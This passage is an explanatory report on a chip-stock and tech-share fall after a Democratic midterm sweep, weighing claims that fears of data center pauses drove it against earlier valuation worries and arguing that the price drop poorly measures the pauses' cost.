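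Many reports linked the fall to fears that the new Democratic governors would pause data centers. In *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, Compton (2026) described investors reassessing the future of data center development. According to Sean, Meta's president told a Wall Street Journal conference that new data centers would be harder to build after the Democratic wins and the local backlash.

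The election probably does not explain the whole fall. Investors already knew many of the results when they bought shares on November 4, and EconoTimes noted that they were also worried about AI companies' high valuations. By the newsletter's figures, the chip index was already about 30 percent below its June peak before the November 5 drop.

Even the part of the fall in share prices that the election caused would be a poor measure of what the local pauses cost the companies. It would reflect how investors expected new governors to treat projects planned for later years, and prices can recover if the expected pauses are short or never happen.
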